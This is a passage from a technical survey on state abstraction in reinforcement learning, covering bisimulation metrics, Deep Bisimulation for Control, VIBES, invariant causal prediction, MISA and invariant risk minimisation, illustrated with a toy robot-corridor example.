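| A best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

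The abstraction in the last row, which keeps only the best actions, fails when an agent must choose between two rooms. Suppose button A leads to a room where pressing A again gives a reward of 1, and button B leads to a room where pressing A gives a reward of 10. A is the best action in both rooms, so the abstraction merges them. A planner using the merged states then has no basis for choosing B over A at the start.

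Merging states can also destroy the Markov property unless the abstraction satisfies model-irrelevance. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) warns of this for abstractions that keep only optimal actions or optimal values. If all the corridor's cells are merged into one group, pressing A twice starting from cell 3 earns 0 the first time and 1 the second, although the agent's abstract state is the same both times.

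A representation that preserves only the optimal action values is enough to act optimally in a fixed environment, but it can fail when the environment changes. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and consider two rooms. In room X, pressing A gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode. In room Y, pressing A gives no reward but leads to a vault, where the next press gives a reward of 1. Pressing B in either room gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. The optimal values are 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B in both rooms, so the third abstraction in the table merges X with Y. If the vault is empty in a new instance, the best action is still A in X but is now B in Y, and no policy on the merged state can take the best action in both rooms. Bisimulation keeps the rooms separate because A gives an immediate reward only in X.

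A bisimulation grouping stays valid in a new instance if the new rewards and transition probabilities still depend only on the group. Emptying the vault meets this condition. The five groups would be useless, however, for a new task in which the agent must go to cell 1 when the walls are red and cell 5 when they are blue, because its rewards depend on colour, which the groups discard.

Walsh and colleagues solve a sample of instances, collect every feature that matters in at least one of them, and ignore all other features in a new target instance. Their example is a grid with coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. Two of the four actions only raise the colour or the counter and incur a penalty, and the penalty for raising the colour depends on the current colour. Keeping the optimal value of every action requires X, Y and the colour, because the colour determines the penalty for an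 action that is never optimal. Keeping the best action and its value requires only X and Y. Keeping the best action without its value requires only X, but planning with X alone gave suboptimal policies in the target grids. The guarantees for the other two representations hold only if the sample of instances is large, because a rare target may depend on a feature that never mattered in the sample.

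### One grouping for several environments

Bisimulation is defined for a single MDP. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues extend it by pooling the states of all instances into one large MDP, with no path from one instance to another, and applying the same test there. Cell 4 in a red corridor and cell 4 in a blue corridor can then share a group even though no robot can move between them.

The instances in a family of block MDPs share latent states, dynamics and rewards, but each instance $e$ has its own emission function $q_e$. A further assumption extends the block structure across the family: if an observation can come from $s$ in one instance and from $s'$ in another, then $s = s'$. A single decoder can therefore recover the latent state in every instance. This decoder is a model-irrelevance abstraction in each instance because the reward depends on an observation only through its latent state, and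 the probability that the next observation decodes to $s'$ is $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which does not depend on $q_e$. The same is true for instances in the family that the agent has never seen.

The argument proves that a good representation exists but does not show how to find it. The decoder that detects bright patches is also a valid abstraction in every red, blue and green corridor, but it fails in the pale yellow one.

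The true decoder can also be finer than necessary. If the latent state includes a fixed wall colour, the decoder produces ten classes where five would do. A less obvious case comes from Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that must touch a target. Freed and colleagues checked which observations their trained encoder placed close together and found arm-and-target configurations that were rotations of one another about the arm's base. The same joint commands solve all of them, so the agent can drop the absolute angle, even though it is part of the simulator's true state.

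The argument requires the environments to share their dynamics. If a family contains both wirings, A is rewarded in cell 4 of one corridor and B in cell 4 of the other. The coarsest bisimulation then has nine groups: cells 1 to 4 under each wiring, plus cell 5, where the episode is over. A single image doesn't show the wiring, so no function of it can compute these groups.

### From groups to distances

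Bisimulation is all or nothing. If 20% of presses fail in one corridor and 20.1% in another, no two matching cells are bisimilar, apart from the goal. The bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs*, give the definition, due to Ferns and colleagues, through an operator that turns one distance function $d$ into another:

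$$F(d)(s,s') = \max_{a}\Big(|R(s,a) - R(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s',a)\big)\Big).$$

Here $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, with $d$ measuring the distance between points. The metric $\tilde d$ is the only bounded distance function that $F$ leaves unchanged. The rewards and dynamics therefore determine $d$ for camera images. Two states are at distance zero exactly when the coarsest bisimulation groups them together.

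We compute $\tilde d$ by starting with zero everywhere and applying $F$ until nothing changes. In the dry corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, the first pass puts cells 3 and 4 at distance 1, because A earns a reward in only one of them. The second pass adds $0.9 \times 1$, because a robot that presses A in cell 3 moves to cell 4, where it can still earn a reward, while a robot that presses A in cell 4 ends its episode. The distance then stays at 1.9. The distance between the red and blue images of the same cell is zero throughout.

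Optimal values can't change faster than this metric:

$$|V^*(s) - V^*(s')| \le \tilde d(s,s').$$

$V^*$ is Lipschitz in $\tilde d$ with constant 1. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues state the result with a looser constant, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which would be 10 here, but a short induction gives 1. Value iteration computes $V^*$ by starting from zero and repeatedly looking one step further ahead. Suppose the current estimates satisfy the inequality. For any action, the two states' rewards differ by at most the first term in $F$, and their discounted expected future values differ by at most the second, since moving probability mass a distance $\tilde d$ changes its value by at most $\tilde d$. So the next estimates also satisfy the inequality, and so does their limit, $V^*$.

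The bound is exact between cell 5 and the others: cell 4 has value 1 and is at distance 1 from cell 5, and cell 3 has value 0.9 and is at distance 0.9. The bound is very loose between cells 3 and 4, whose values differ by 0.1 but which are 1.9 apart. This is because the metric measures differences in behaviour, and states with similar values can still behave differently.

Bisimulation metrics are slow to compute exactly. *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2012) identifies the Wasserstein term as the part that takes the most computation, and the exact method needs it for every action and every pair of states. Ten thousand images make about 50 million pairs. The maximum over actions is also hard to compute when actions are continuous, as with motor torques.

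Castro (2020) removed the maximum by comparing states only under the agent's current policy $\pi$:

$$d^\pi(s,s') = |R^\pi(s) - R^\pi(s')| + \gamma\, W_{d^\pi}\big(P^\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, P^\pi(\cdot \mid s')\big),$$

where $R^\pi$ and $P^\pi$ average over the policy's actions. This is much cheaper, but the distance now inherits the policy's habits. Suppose a half-trained robot presses A between red walls and B between blue ones. From cell 3 it reaches the goal in the red corridor and never does in the blue one, so the two images of cell 3 end up 0.9 apart, although nothing relevant distinguishes them. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, show that even an optimal policy can cause this, if it breaks ties between equally good actions according to the background. The policy-based distance can also be too small. Two states that differ only in what B does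 are at distance zero under a policy that never presses B, which is a poor basis for transfer to a task where B matters.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues brought the policy-based metric to camera images in 2020 with Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). DBC trains an encoder $\phi$, a neural network that turns an image into a short list of numbers (its code), so that distances between codes match the metric. It draws two recorded steps from memory, with observations $x_1, x_2$, actions $a_1, a_2$ and rewards $r_1, r_2$. As Luo and colleagues write it out, the loss is

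$$\Big(\|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_1 - |r_1 - r_2| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid \phi(x_1),a_1),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \phi(x_2),a_2)\big)\Big)^2.$$

The learned model $\hat P$ predicts the next code as a Gaussian distribution with independent components. For two such distributions with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$, $W_2$, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, has the simple formula $\sqrt{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \|\sigma_1-\sigma_2\|^2}$. Training holds the last two terms fixed as a target and adjusts only the distance between the codes. The encoder also feeds the policy, a reward predictor and the model $\hat P$, each with its own loss.

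The loss compares single reward samples instead of the average rewards that the metric uses. If the robot presses A in cell 4 on 90% of visits, two visits earn different rewards 18% of the time, so the loss pushes images of the same cell apart by 0.18 on average. A later method, RAP, corrects for this by taking the mean squared reward gap, subtracting the variance of each reward and then taking the square root. Here that gives $0.18 - 0.09 - 0.09 = 0$, the correct distance between images of the same cell. The loss also uses rewards recorded under older policies, while the metric is defined for the current one.

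When rewards are sparse, the encoder can fail to learn to tell the cells apart. Until the robot first reaches cell 5, every recorded reward is zero. An encoder that gives all images the same code, with a model that predicts that code, then has a loss of exactly zero. Training the reward predictor does not prevent this, because a constant fits its data too. Better approximation would not help either, because the true metric of an environment without rewards is zero everywhere. The encoder needs some other training signal to distinguish the cells. A 2021 successor called DBC-normed originally included both a bonus reward that the agent generates for itself and a loss for predicting the agent's actions.

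DBC-normed also limits how far apart codes can be. The distance between two states is at most the range of rewards divided by $1-\gamma$, which is 100 for rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. DBC-normed therefore shrinks any code whose length is more than half that limit.

### Do learned metrics help?

Early papers on these methods mostly reported returns on a few tasks with grey-scale videos playing behind a simulated robot. Luo and colleagues ran a much larger test, comparing five metric-learning methods (DBC, DBC-normed, MICo, SimSR and RAP) with two baselines on 370 combinations of task and noise. They used 20 control tasks with numerical observations and 14 with images, and the noise ranged from random numbers to photographs and colour videos. One baseline was SAC, a standard algorithm with no special representation loss. The other, DeepMDP, trains its encoder to predict the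 reward and the next encoded state, without computing distances between states.

DBC did worst overall. SimSR did best on numerical observations and RAP on images, but SAC and DeepMDP were strong throughout. RAP's win is weak evidence for metric learning, because the study used RAP's published setting, which almost switches metric learning off. Much of SimSR's lead came from two ingredients besides its metric, a loss for predicting the next code and normalisation, which keeps the codes at a fixed scale. When Luo and colleagues added a common form of normalisation to DeepMDP, its return on one hard task, turning a spinner to a target angle, rose from 168 to 926 out of 1,000. On the same task, SimSR scored 885 without this addition and 917 with it, while DBC stayed below 100 either way.

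Returns mix the quality of the representation with everything else in the agent, so the study also measured how well each encoder ignored noise. Let Pos be the average distance between the codes of two observations that share the task-relevant state but differ in noise, and Neg the average distance between the codes of two randomly drawn observations. The denoising factor is

$$\frac{\text{Neg} - \text{Pos}}{\text{Neg} + \text{Pos}},$$

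which is 1 for a perfect encoder and about 0 for one that noise affects as much as everything else. On six of the numerical tasks, they trained separate encoders on the metric loss alone, using data that the same kind of SAC agent collected for every method. These encoders filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their own next code. Adding a metric loss to that prediction loss generally brought no improvement. This is the most direct evidence on whether the distances themselves help, and it is mostly negative, though it covers only simulated control tasks and one underlying algorithm.

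Freed and colleagues aim for the bisimulation relation itself rather than a distance. Their method, VIBES, trains an encoder to predict the reward and a model to predict the next code from the current code and action. An adversary network predicts the next code from the full history of observations. If the adversary does better, the current code has lost something relevant, and training penalises the gap. Where a perfect score is attainable, the best encoders under this objective group histories by a bisimulation. Keeping everything is also a bisimulation, so the objective alone does not favour discarding the background. VIBES encourages this by adding a small, fixed amount of noise to the codes, which limits how much information they can carry, but the theory does not cover this effect.

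VIBES was tested on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, in which videos play behind the robot, its colours change and the camera moves. The test used background videos that the agents had not seen in training. After 500,000 steps VIBES averaged 701, against 599 for HRSSM, an earlier bisimulation-based method, and 68 for DBC. SimSR and RAP were not in the comparison. VIBES averaged 606 without the adversary, and 417 when pixel reconstruction replaced it. So predicting rewards and next codes accounted for most of the score, as in the 2025 study, and the adversary added a smaller but useful gain.

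An agent can perform well even when its representation keeps the background. On two robot-arm tasks set in front of real indoor scenes, DreamerV3, which learns by reconstructing images, did as well as VIBES but used about three times as many parameters. On the cube-lifting task, 41% of the nearest neighbours of a DreamerV3 code came from the same scene, against 8% for VIBES and about 1% by chance. Both agents trained and ran on the same pool of 88 scenes, so the result shows that VIBES needs fewer parameters but does not test transfer to new scenes.

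VIBES has to relearn its representation when the reward changes, because it discards whatever the old reward did not depend on. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) drops the reward term from the metric so that one representation can serve many tasks. Taken literally, the fixed-point equation without rewards has only one solution, in which the distance between any two states is zero, so such a method depends on some other part of its training to distinguish states.

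The backgrounds in the training data also limit what an encoder can learn from any of these losses. When Luo and colleagues trained agents with a single still image as the background and tested them with another, every method performed poorly, whereas agents trained with video backgrounds did better. A bisimulation metric assigns distance zero to two images of the same state, whatever the background, but the loss can enforce this only for pairs of images in the training data. If there is only one training background, no pair differs in background alone.

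## Families that differ only in what the agent observes

An agent that trains in several instances sees the same states against different backgrounds, but it isn't told which image of a red corridor matches which image of a blue one. Researchers have tried to find the shared state by searching for relationships that hold in every training instance, and by steering the agent into the same states in each.

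### One emission function per instance

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues define a family of block MDPs in which only the emission function differs between instances. They write this function as $q_e(\eta, s)$ for instance $e$, where $s$ is the latent state and $\eta$ is a noise variable. In the corridor, $\eta$ could represent the lighting and the camera's sensor noise.

In the basic version, as in a single block MDP, the environment draws $\eta$ afresh at every step. A relaxed version gives the noise its own dynamics, so that a wall colour can last for an episode:

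$$P_e(s',\eta' \mid s,\eta,a) = p(s' \mid s,a)\; p_e(\eta' \mid s,\eta).$$

The second factor, the noise, can differ between instances. It may depend on the latent state, as wheel tracks on the floor depend on where the robot has been, but it never affects the next latent state or the reward. Luo and colleagues use a narrower model, the exogenous block MDP, in which the noise evolves independently of the latent state. A video playing behind a robot fits both models, but wheel tracks fit only the relaxed model.

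### A mirrored camera

A single decoder can work for the whole family only if each observation means the same state in every instance. A family can fail this condition even if every instance is a block MDP. Suppose a ceiling camera shows the five cells in a row, with the robot as a dot, and in a second instance the camera mirrors the picture. Each instance is easy to decode alone, because a dot in place $k$ means cell $k$ under the normal camera and cell $6-k$ under the mirrored one. But no single decoder works in both, because a dot in place 4 means cell 4 in the first instance and cell 2 in the second.

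This makes it impossible to predict values accurately. With the goal in cell 5 and $\gamma = 0.9$, cell 4 is worth 1 and cell 2 is worth 0.81. If the picture comes from the two instances equally often, any single prediction of its value is off by at least 0.095 on average. Zhang and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind for families in which different states share an observation.

The best button is A in both cells, so the policy's performance doesn't suffer here. If the goal were in cell 3, the robot would have to press B in cell 4 and A in cell 2, and no rule based on the current image alone could choose correctly in both instances. A robot with memory could press A, watch which way the dot moves, and infer the camera's orientation, which would then be a hidden context much like the wiring.

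A printed sign on the wall would also solve the problem. Its letters would appear backwards in the mirrored instance, so the two cameras would never produce the same picture and one decoder could handle both instances.

### When test images share nothing with training images

The sign also shows that the rule is weak. If no image occurs in more than one instance, the rule holds whatever the images mean, and training provides no information about the images in a new instance.

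Suppose the goal is in cell 3 and episodes start in cell 2 or cell 4. Consider two possible new instances, each with one picture per cell and no pictures from training. In the first, picture P shows cell 2 and picture Q shows cell 4. The second swaps P and Q. Both instances satisfy the definition, and the training data are the same whichever comes next, so a trained robot that sees P at the start presses A with the same probability $u$ in both. Pressing A is right in only one of them, so the robot's first press is right with probability $u$ in one instance and $1-u$ in the other. No training method can therefore guarantee better than even odds in both. The same argument applies to any two states that need different actions.

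In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) says that transfer may be impossible unless the emission functions share some structure. Zhang and colleagues analyse the case where each observation is a list of variables, some of which make up the latent state while the rest are noise. Learning a representation then means choosing among the variables. For example, the robot might receive its cell number, the wall colour and the room temperature without knowing which of them matter.

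### Invariant causal prediction

Their method for choosing comes from statistics. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, look for the causes of a target $Y$ among candidate variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, using data from several environments. They assume that some set $S^*$ of the candidates satisfies

$$Y = g(X_{S^*}, \varepsilon),$$

where the function $g$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon$ are the same in every environment, and $\varepsilon$ is independent of $X_{S^*}$. The candidates themselves may have any distribution in each environment. The direct causes of $Y$ form such a set if no environment intervenes on $Y$ itself and no hidden variable influences both $Y$ and its causes.

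The procedure tests every subset of the candidates. A subset passes if its relationship to $Y$ looks the same in all environments. The procedure returns the variables that all passing subsets have in common.

For example, let $Y$ be the level of a river, which equals rainfall plus noise of variance 1. A gauge measures the level with some error. Rainfall and gauge error both have variance 1 in town 1 and variance 4 in town 2.

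| Candidate causes | Town 1 | Town 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Level has variance 2 | Level has variance 5 | Fails |
| Rainfall | Slope 1, remaining variance 1 | Slope 1, remaining variance 1 | Passes |
| Gauge | Slope 0.67 | Slope 0.56 | Fails |
| Rainfall and gauge | Weight 0.5 on the gauge | Weight 0.2 on the gauge | Fails |

The gauge helps predict the level in both towns, but the best way to use it depends on how reliable it is. Only rainfall passes, so the procedure returns rainfall.

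If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, the output contains only members of $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This is because the output is the intersection of the sets that pass, so whenever $S^*$ passes, the output cannot contain anything outside it.

However, the output can leave out real causes. If the towns differed only in their gauges, the river level would have variance 2 in both, so the empty set would pass and the output would be empty. The same happens whenever there is only one environment. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the procedure finds every direct cause, given enough data, if each variable other than $Y$ is intervened on alone in some environment. A single extra environment that changes the noise of all these variables at once also suffices.

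### The causal ancestors of reward

The direct causes of reward are not enough for reinforcement learning, because a variable can affect reward several steps later, as the velocities do in CartPole. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep all the causal ancestors of reward, meaning every variable that influences it directly or through a chain of other variables. They prove that keeping these variables and dropping the rest gives a model-irrelevance abstraction in every instance of the family. The theorem has five premises:

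1. Every observation reveals its latent state, and does so consistently across instances.
2. The observation is a list of variables, and the latent state consists of some of them.
3. The variables at one step affect only the current reward and the variables at the next step. Given the current observation, the next values of different variables are independent. Lyle gives an example that violates this, in which one coin flip sets two variables at every step. The process is Markov, but the list omits the coin, which is their common cause.
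4. Each instance arises from an intervention on a single variable, which either fixes its value or changes how it varies.
5. The interventions leave the ancestors of reward alone. Locking a robot's joint, for example, would change the latent dynamics and take the instance out of the family.

The proof relies on the set of ancestors including the causes of all its members. The next values of these variables therefore depend only on their current values, and by the fifth premise this dependence is the same in every instance. The reward also depends only on variables in the set. So two observations that agree on these variables have equal rewards and equal chances of moving to each group, whichever instances they come from.

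The theorem specifies which variables to keep, but the agent still has to find them. Suppose a ceiling lamp was off throughout training. An abstraction that keeps the lamp reading is valid in every training instance, so the agent has no evidence that the reading is irrelevant. If the lamp flickers in a new instance, the abstraction's transition probabilities no longer match those from training.

The theorem is also in tension with the conditions for finding the variables, because Peters and colleagues' first condition requires interventions on the ancestors, which the fifth premise forbids. Lyle resolves this by applying the premise only to test instances. A robot used in training may have a locked joint, which helps reveal what causes what, and the agent can then learn its values in instances that belong to the family. Alternatively, training can fix each irrelevant variable in turn, and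 the procedure can return the largest set that passes instead of the intersection. Both approaches require someone to arrange for the right things to vary.

### Choosing variables one target at a time

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, linear MISA (for "model-irrelevance state abstraction"), runs invariant causal prediction repeatedly. They try it on an environment with three variables:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2' = x_2 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad x_3' = x_2 + \varepsilon_3.$$

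The reward is a linear function of $x_1$ and $x_2$. There are three training instances, which differ in the distributions of the noise terms. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the reward as its target and finds the causes $x_1$ and $x_2$.
2. It takes the next value of $x_1$ as its target and finds only $x_1$.
3. It takes the next value of $x_2$ as its target and finds only $x_2$. Nothing new has turned up, so it stops.

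The variable $x_3$ never enters the set. It carries information about $x_2$, but only because $x_2$ causes it. To keep the overall error probability below $\alpha$, each search uses the level $\alpha/n$, where $n$ is the number of variables.

The experimenters then fitted one linear predictor to the selected variables and another to all three, and tested both in instances with $x_3$ fixed at new values. The first had no generalisation error, but the second's error grew with $x_3$, since even a weight of 0.01 causes an error of 10 when $x_3$ is 1,000. The example isolates the mechanism, but the test is severe because any predictor with a nonzero weight on $x_3$ fails if the intervention is large enough.

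The computation needed to search all subsets grows quickly with the number of variables, and twenty variables have about a million subsets. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the number of causes, and a limit of three would leave 1,351 subsets. They also suggest discarding unpromising variables first with an ordinary regression. If that step is reliable enough, the method still guarantees a confidence of $1-2\alpha$, down from $1-\alpha$.

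Neither remedy makes the method work on images, because no single pixel holds the robot's cell. Experiments by Luo and colleagues suggest how much this matters. Adding more noise variables made tasks little harder when agents received them separately from the true variables, but tasks remained difficult when a random projection mixed the two, so that every number the agent received contained some of each.

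### Learning a shared code from images

For images, Zhang and colleagues replace the search with neural networks trained by gradient descent. A shared encoder $\phi$ produces a code that should hold the latent state. A second encoder $\psi_e$, specific to instance $e$, produces a code for everything else. The model $f_s$ predicts the next shared code, while $f_\eta^e$ predicts the next instance-specific code. A decoder network $D$ then reconstructs the next image from both predictions. The training objective, which the encoder minimises, is

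$$\sum_e \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(D(f_s(\phi(x),a),\, f_\eta^e(\psi_e(x),a)) - x'\big)^2 + \alpha_R\big(\hat R(\phi(x),a,\phi(x')) - r\big)^2 - \alpha_C\, H\big(C(\phi(x))\big)\Big].$$

The second term trains the reward model $\hat R$, which takes only shared codes as input. The third involves a classifier $C$ that learns to predict the instance from the shared code, while the encoder learns to maximise the entropy $H$, or uncertainty, of those predictions. The weights $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$ balance the terms.

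Suppose the robot trains in one red corridor and one blue corridor. The decoder needs the wall colour to draw the next image, but it can get the colour from either code. If the shared code contains the colour, the classifier identifies the corridor with certainty and the entropy is zero. Moving the colour into the instance-specific code raises the entropy, to at most $\log 2$.

The shared code could omit the cell in the same way. The decoder can get the cell from the instance-specific code, and predicting reward doesn't require distinguishing cell 1 from cell 2, since neither leads directly to a reward. The theorem about causal ancestors doesn't prevent this, because it applies to choosing among given variables, not to a learned encoder.

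### Experiments with Cheetah and CartPole

Zhang and colleagues tested nonlinear MISA on two simulated tasks, with ten random seeds per experiment. In Cheetah Run, a two-legged body must run, and in CartPole Swing-up, a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it.

| Task | Training instances | Test instances | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what happens next in Cheetah Run | Two background colours | Two new colours | Prediction error |
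| Imitate an expert in Cheetah Run | Two camera angles | A third angle | Error in predicted actions |
| Learn CartPole Swing-up by reinforcement learning | An extra variable equal to 1 or 2 times a true one | The extra variable is 3 times the true one | Generalisation gap |

In the first experiment, MISA trained on two colours predicted better in the new colours than a single model trained on the same pooled data. MISA trained on one colour kept background information in its representation. Invariant risk minimisation started with a much higher error, improved slowly and was hard to tune.

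The camera experiment is a harder test of the idea, because turning a camera changes the whole image instead of adding an irrelevant variable. The expert learned from the body's true joint positions and speeds, and the imitators had to predict the expert's actions from images. Every method's error at the new angle rose during training, but MISA's rose more slowly, which suggests that it delayed overfitting to the two training angles without preventing it.

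The CartPole agents received numbers instead of images. The experimenters added noise to one true variable and supplied a clean copy of it, multiplied by a factor that depended on the instance. This encourages an agent to rely on the copy, which misleads it when the factor changes. The agents also received a label identifying the instance. MISA had a smaller generalisation gap than invariant risk minimisation, and a much smaller gap than SAC trained on both instances together. SAC failed to generalise even without the added noise. But a small gap is weaker evidence than a high test return.

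These experiments show that explicitly training for invariance can help with only two training instances, but they cover mild and isolated changes. Luo and colleagues' 2025 study of visual distractions tested 84 combinations of image task and distraction under the same conditions as training, and another 56 with unseen distractions. Most earlier studies had tested only unseen distractions, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent failed because its observations were noisy or because they were new. In the 2025 study, grey-scale videos added little difficulty, but independent random noise on the pixels remained hard.

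### Why invariant risk minimisation can fail

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, was the model for nonlinear MISA. It looks for a representation on which one and the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. Solving this problem exactly is difficult, so the practical version uses a single multiplier $w$ as the predictor and minimises

$$\sum_e \left[L_e(\phi) + \lambda \left|\frac{\partial L_e(w\,\phi)}{\partial w}\right|^2_{w=1}\right],$$

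where $L_e$ is the prediction error in environment $e$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would not reduce the error in any environment.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this condition can be too weak. In their example, the task is to predict a label of $+1$ or $-1$ from two signals. The first signal matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The second matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error.

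| Method | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact invariant risk minimisation | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Version with a single multiplier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The exact method ignores the second signal and does equally well in every environment, while the single-multiplier version relies on that signal and does worse than ordinary training. Its predictions have a strength of about 0.96 when the signals agree and about 0.29 when they disagree. These two numbers are enough to satisfy one scaling condition in each training environment. Kamath and colleagues prove that even infinitely many training environments do not always fix this. Limited data cause a further problem, because a relationship that is invariant in the true distributions usually looks slightly different in two samples.

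*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines how many training environments invariant risk minimization needs. In its classification problem, some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the relationship varies for $d$ others. If the observations are a linear function of both kinds of features, the method finds the best invariant predictor when it has more than $d$ training environments. With $d$ or fewer, its solution relies on the varying features. A background with 50 varying features would therefore require at least 51 environments.

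For nonlinear observations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost minimises the penalised objective and behaves like the invariant one on nearly all training data. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a predictor from ordinary training. If the relationship between the varying features and the label reverses there, its accuracy falls to almost zero.

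These particular results do not apply to MISA because it does not use the gradient penalty, and Zhang and colleagues' experiments support the critics' view that the penalty works poorly. But nobody has proved that MISA's classifier does better in general, and it has a different weakness.

### When the classifier erases the state

MISA's encoder must produce representations that don't reveal which instance an observation comes from. This requirement is reasonable if the agent visits each state as often in one instance as in another, but an agent whose policy responds to the background will visit some states more often in some instances than in others.

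Suppose a half-trained robot spends 80% of its time in cell 4 and 20% in cell 2 when the walls are red, and the reverse when they are blue. An ideal code would reveal only the cell. But the classifier could guess the wall colour correctly 80% of the time from the cell alone, so training would push the encoder to hide the cell. If the codes have the same distribution in both corridors, then so do any guesses about the cell based on them. If those guesses are always right in the red corridor, they must be "cell 4" 80% of the time in both corridors. The robot is in cell 4 only 20% of the time in the blue corridor, so at least 60% of the guesses there must be wrong.

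*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves a general trade-off of this kind for classifiers trained on labelled data from one domain and unlabelled data from another. If label frequencies differ between the domains, using a representation that hides the domain puts a lower bound on the combined error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) notes that the bound applies to any algorithm and concludes that learning such representations is fundamentally flawed in these cases. In examples from *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), ordinary training on the labelled domain alone does better than methods that force the two domains to look alike.

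The danger remains even when the frequencies are equal. Zhao and colleagues also describe two domains whose codes match perfectly, even though any classifier's error rates in the two domains add up to 1. In the corridor, the encoder could give cell 2 with red walls the same code as cell 4 with blue walls, and vice versa. If the robot visits both cells equally often, the classifier cannot detect the mix-up. MISA has some protection because it observes rewards in all its training instances. Its reward loss would catch this swap, since pressing A earns a reward in cell 4 but not in cell 2, but it would not catch a swap of cells 1 and 2.

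Lyle acknowledges that policies may visit different states in different instances, especially early in training, and gives this as the reason for using numerical observations in the CartPole experiment. The paper's test of full reinforcement learning therefore doesn't include images, where hiding which instance an observation came from is most likely to erase important information.

### Replaying the same actions

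In *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs*, Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021) address this weakness by controlling which states they compare. They add a goal to the multi-environment block MDP. The policy receives an observation and a goal, such as an image of a door at a certain angle, and must reach the latent state that the goal specifies.

A bisimulation grouping depends on the reward, so in this setting each goal could need its own grouping. Han and colleagues instead aim for "perfect alignment", where two observations have the same code if and only if they come from the same latent state. Such a code may keep more information than any single goal requires, but it works for all of them.

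To find matching observations, the method records a sequence of actions in one instance and replays it in the others. A robot that starts in cell 3 of a dry corridor and presses B, A, A ends in cell 4, whether the walls are red or blue. The resulting images can be matched without identifying the cell. An alignment loss pulls the codes of matched images together by comparing averages of random functions of those codes across instances. Giving every image the same code would also minimise this loss, so another loss pushes randomly chosen codes from the same instance apart.

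They added both losses to Skew-Fit, an algorithm that trains an agent to reach automatically generated goals. Replayed sequences made up about 15% of the data. They trained a simulated robot arm in three instances with different backgrounds, desk surfaces and object appearances, then tested it in unseen ones, including some with video backgrounds. The table shows the final distance from the goal (for the door, the difference in angle), averaged over seven seeds, so lower is better. RAD randomly alters the training images. The last row shows the result for Skew-Fit trained and tested in the same single instance.

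| Method | Reach | Door | Push | Pick up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew-Fit | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.086 | 0.037 |
| Skew-Fit with RAD | 0.105 | 0.162 | 0.082 | 0.040 |
| MISA | 0.239 | 0.255 | 0.099 | 0.043 |
| DBC | 0.185 | 0.320 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| Skew-Fit with alignment | 0.076 | 0.106 | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| Skew-Fit, single instance | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.020 |

Alignment closed between 53% and 64% of the gap between Skew-Fit and the single-instance result. MISA and DBC did worse than Skew-Fit on every task, even though only they received the true distance to the goal as their reward. Han and colleagues suspect that this is because the tasks have many goals, since both methods aim for a bisimulation. The comparison therefore doesn't show how MISA would compare with alignment on a task with one fixed goal.

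An ablation on the door task is better evidence about erased states. Applying the alignment loss to ordinary data instead of replayed sequences mixed the codes of different states, and the agent learned poorly even in its training instances. With replayed data and both losses, codes for the same state were closer together in unseen instances too, and variants with better-matched codes generally performed better there.

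Replaying actions works best when the dynamics are nearly deterministic. If 20% of presses fail, two robots that make the same three presses succeed and fail on the same ones only 31% of the time. The distribution of states still matches across instances, but each group mixes several cells, so the alignment loss gives less precise information about which images belong together. The method also needs the same starting state in every instance and backgrounds that stay still during training. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, but on a physical robot someone would have to put every object back before each replay.

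## Families whose dynamics or rewards depend on a hidden context

Replaying the same button presses in every corridor pairs images of the same cell only if the buttons do the same thing in each corridor. From cell 3, the presses B, A, A lead to cell 4 under standard wiring and to cell 2 under swapped wiring, so an alignment loss would pull the codes of two different cells together. Researchers have defined four kinds of family in which the dynamics or rewards can differ. Their names are similar, but their definitions differ in what may vary and in what the agent knows about it.

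### Contextual MDPs and hidden-parameter MDPs

Hallak and colleagues define a contextual MDP as a set of contexts with a function that maps each context $c$ to an MDP:

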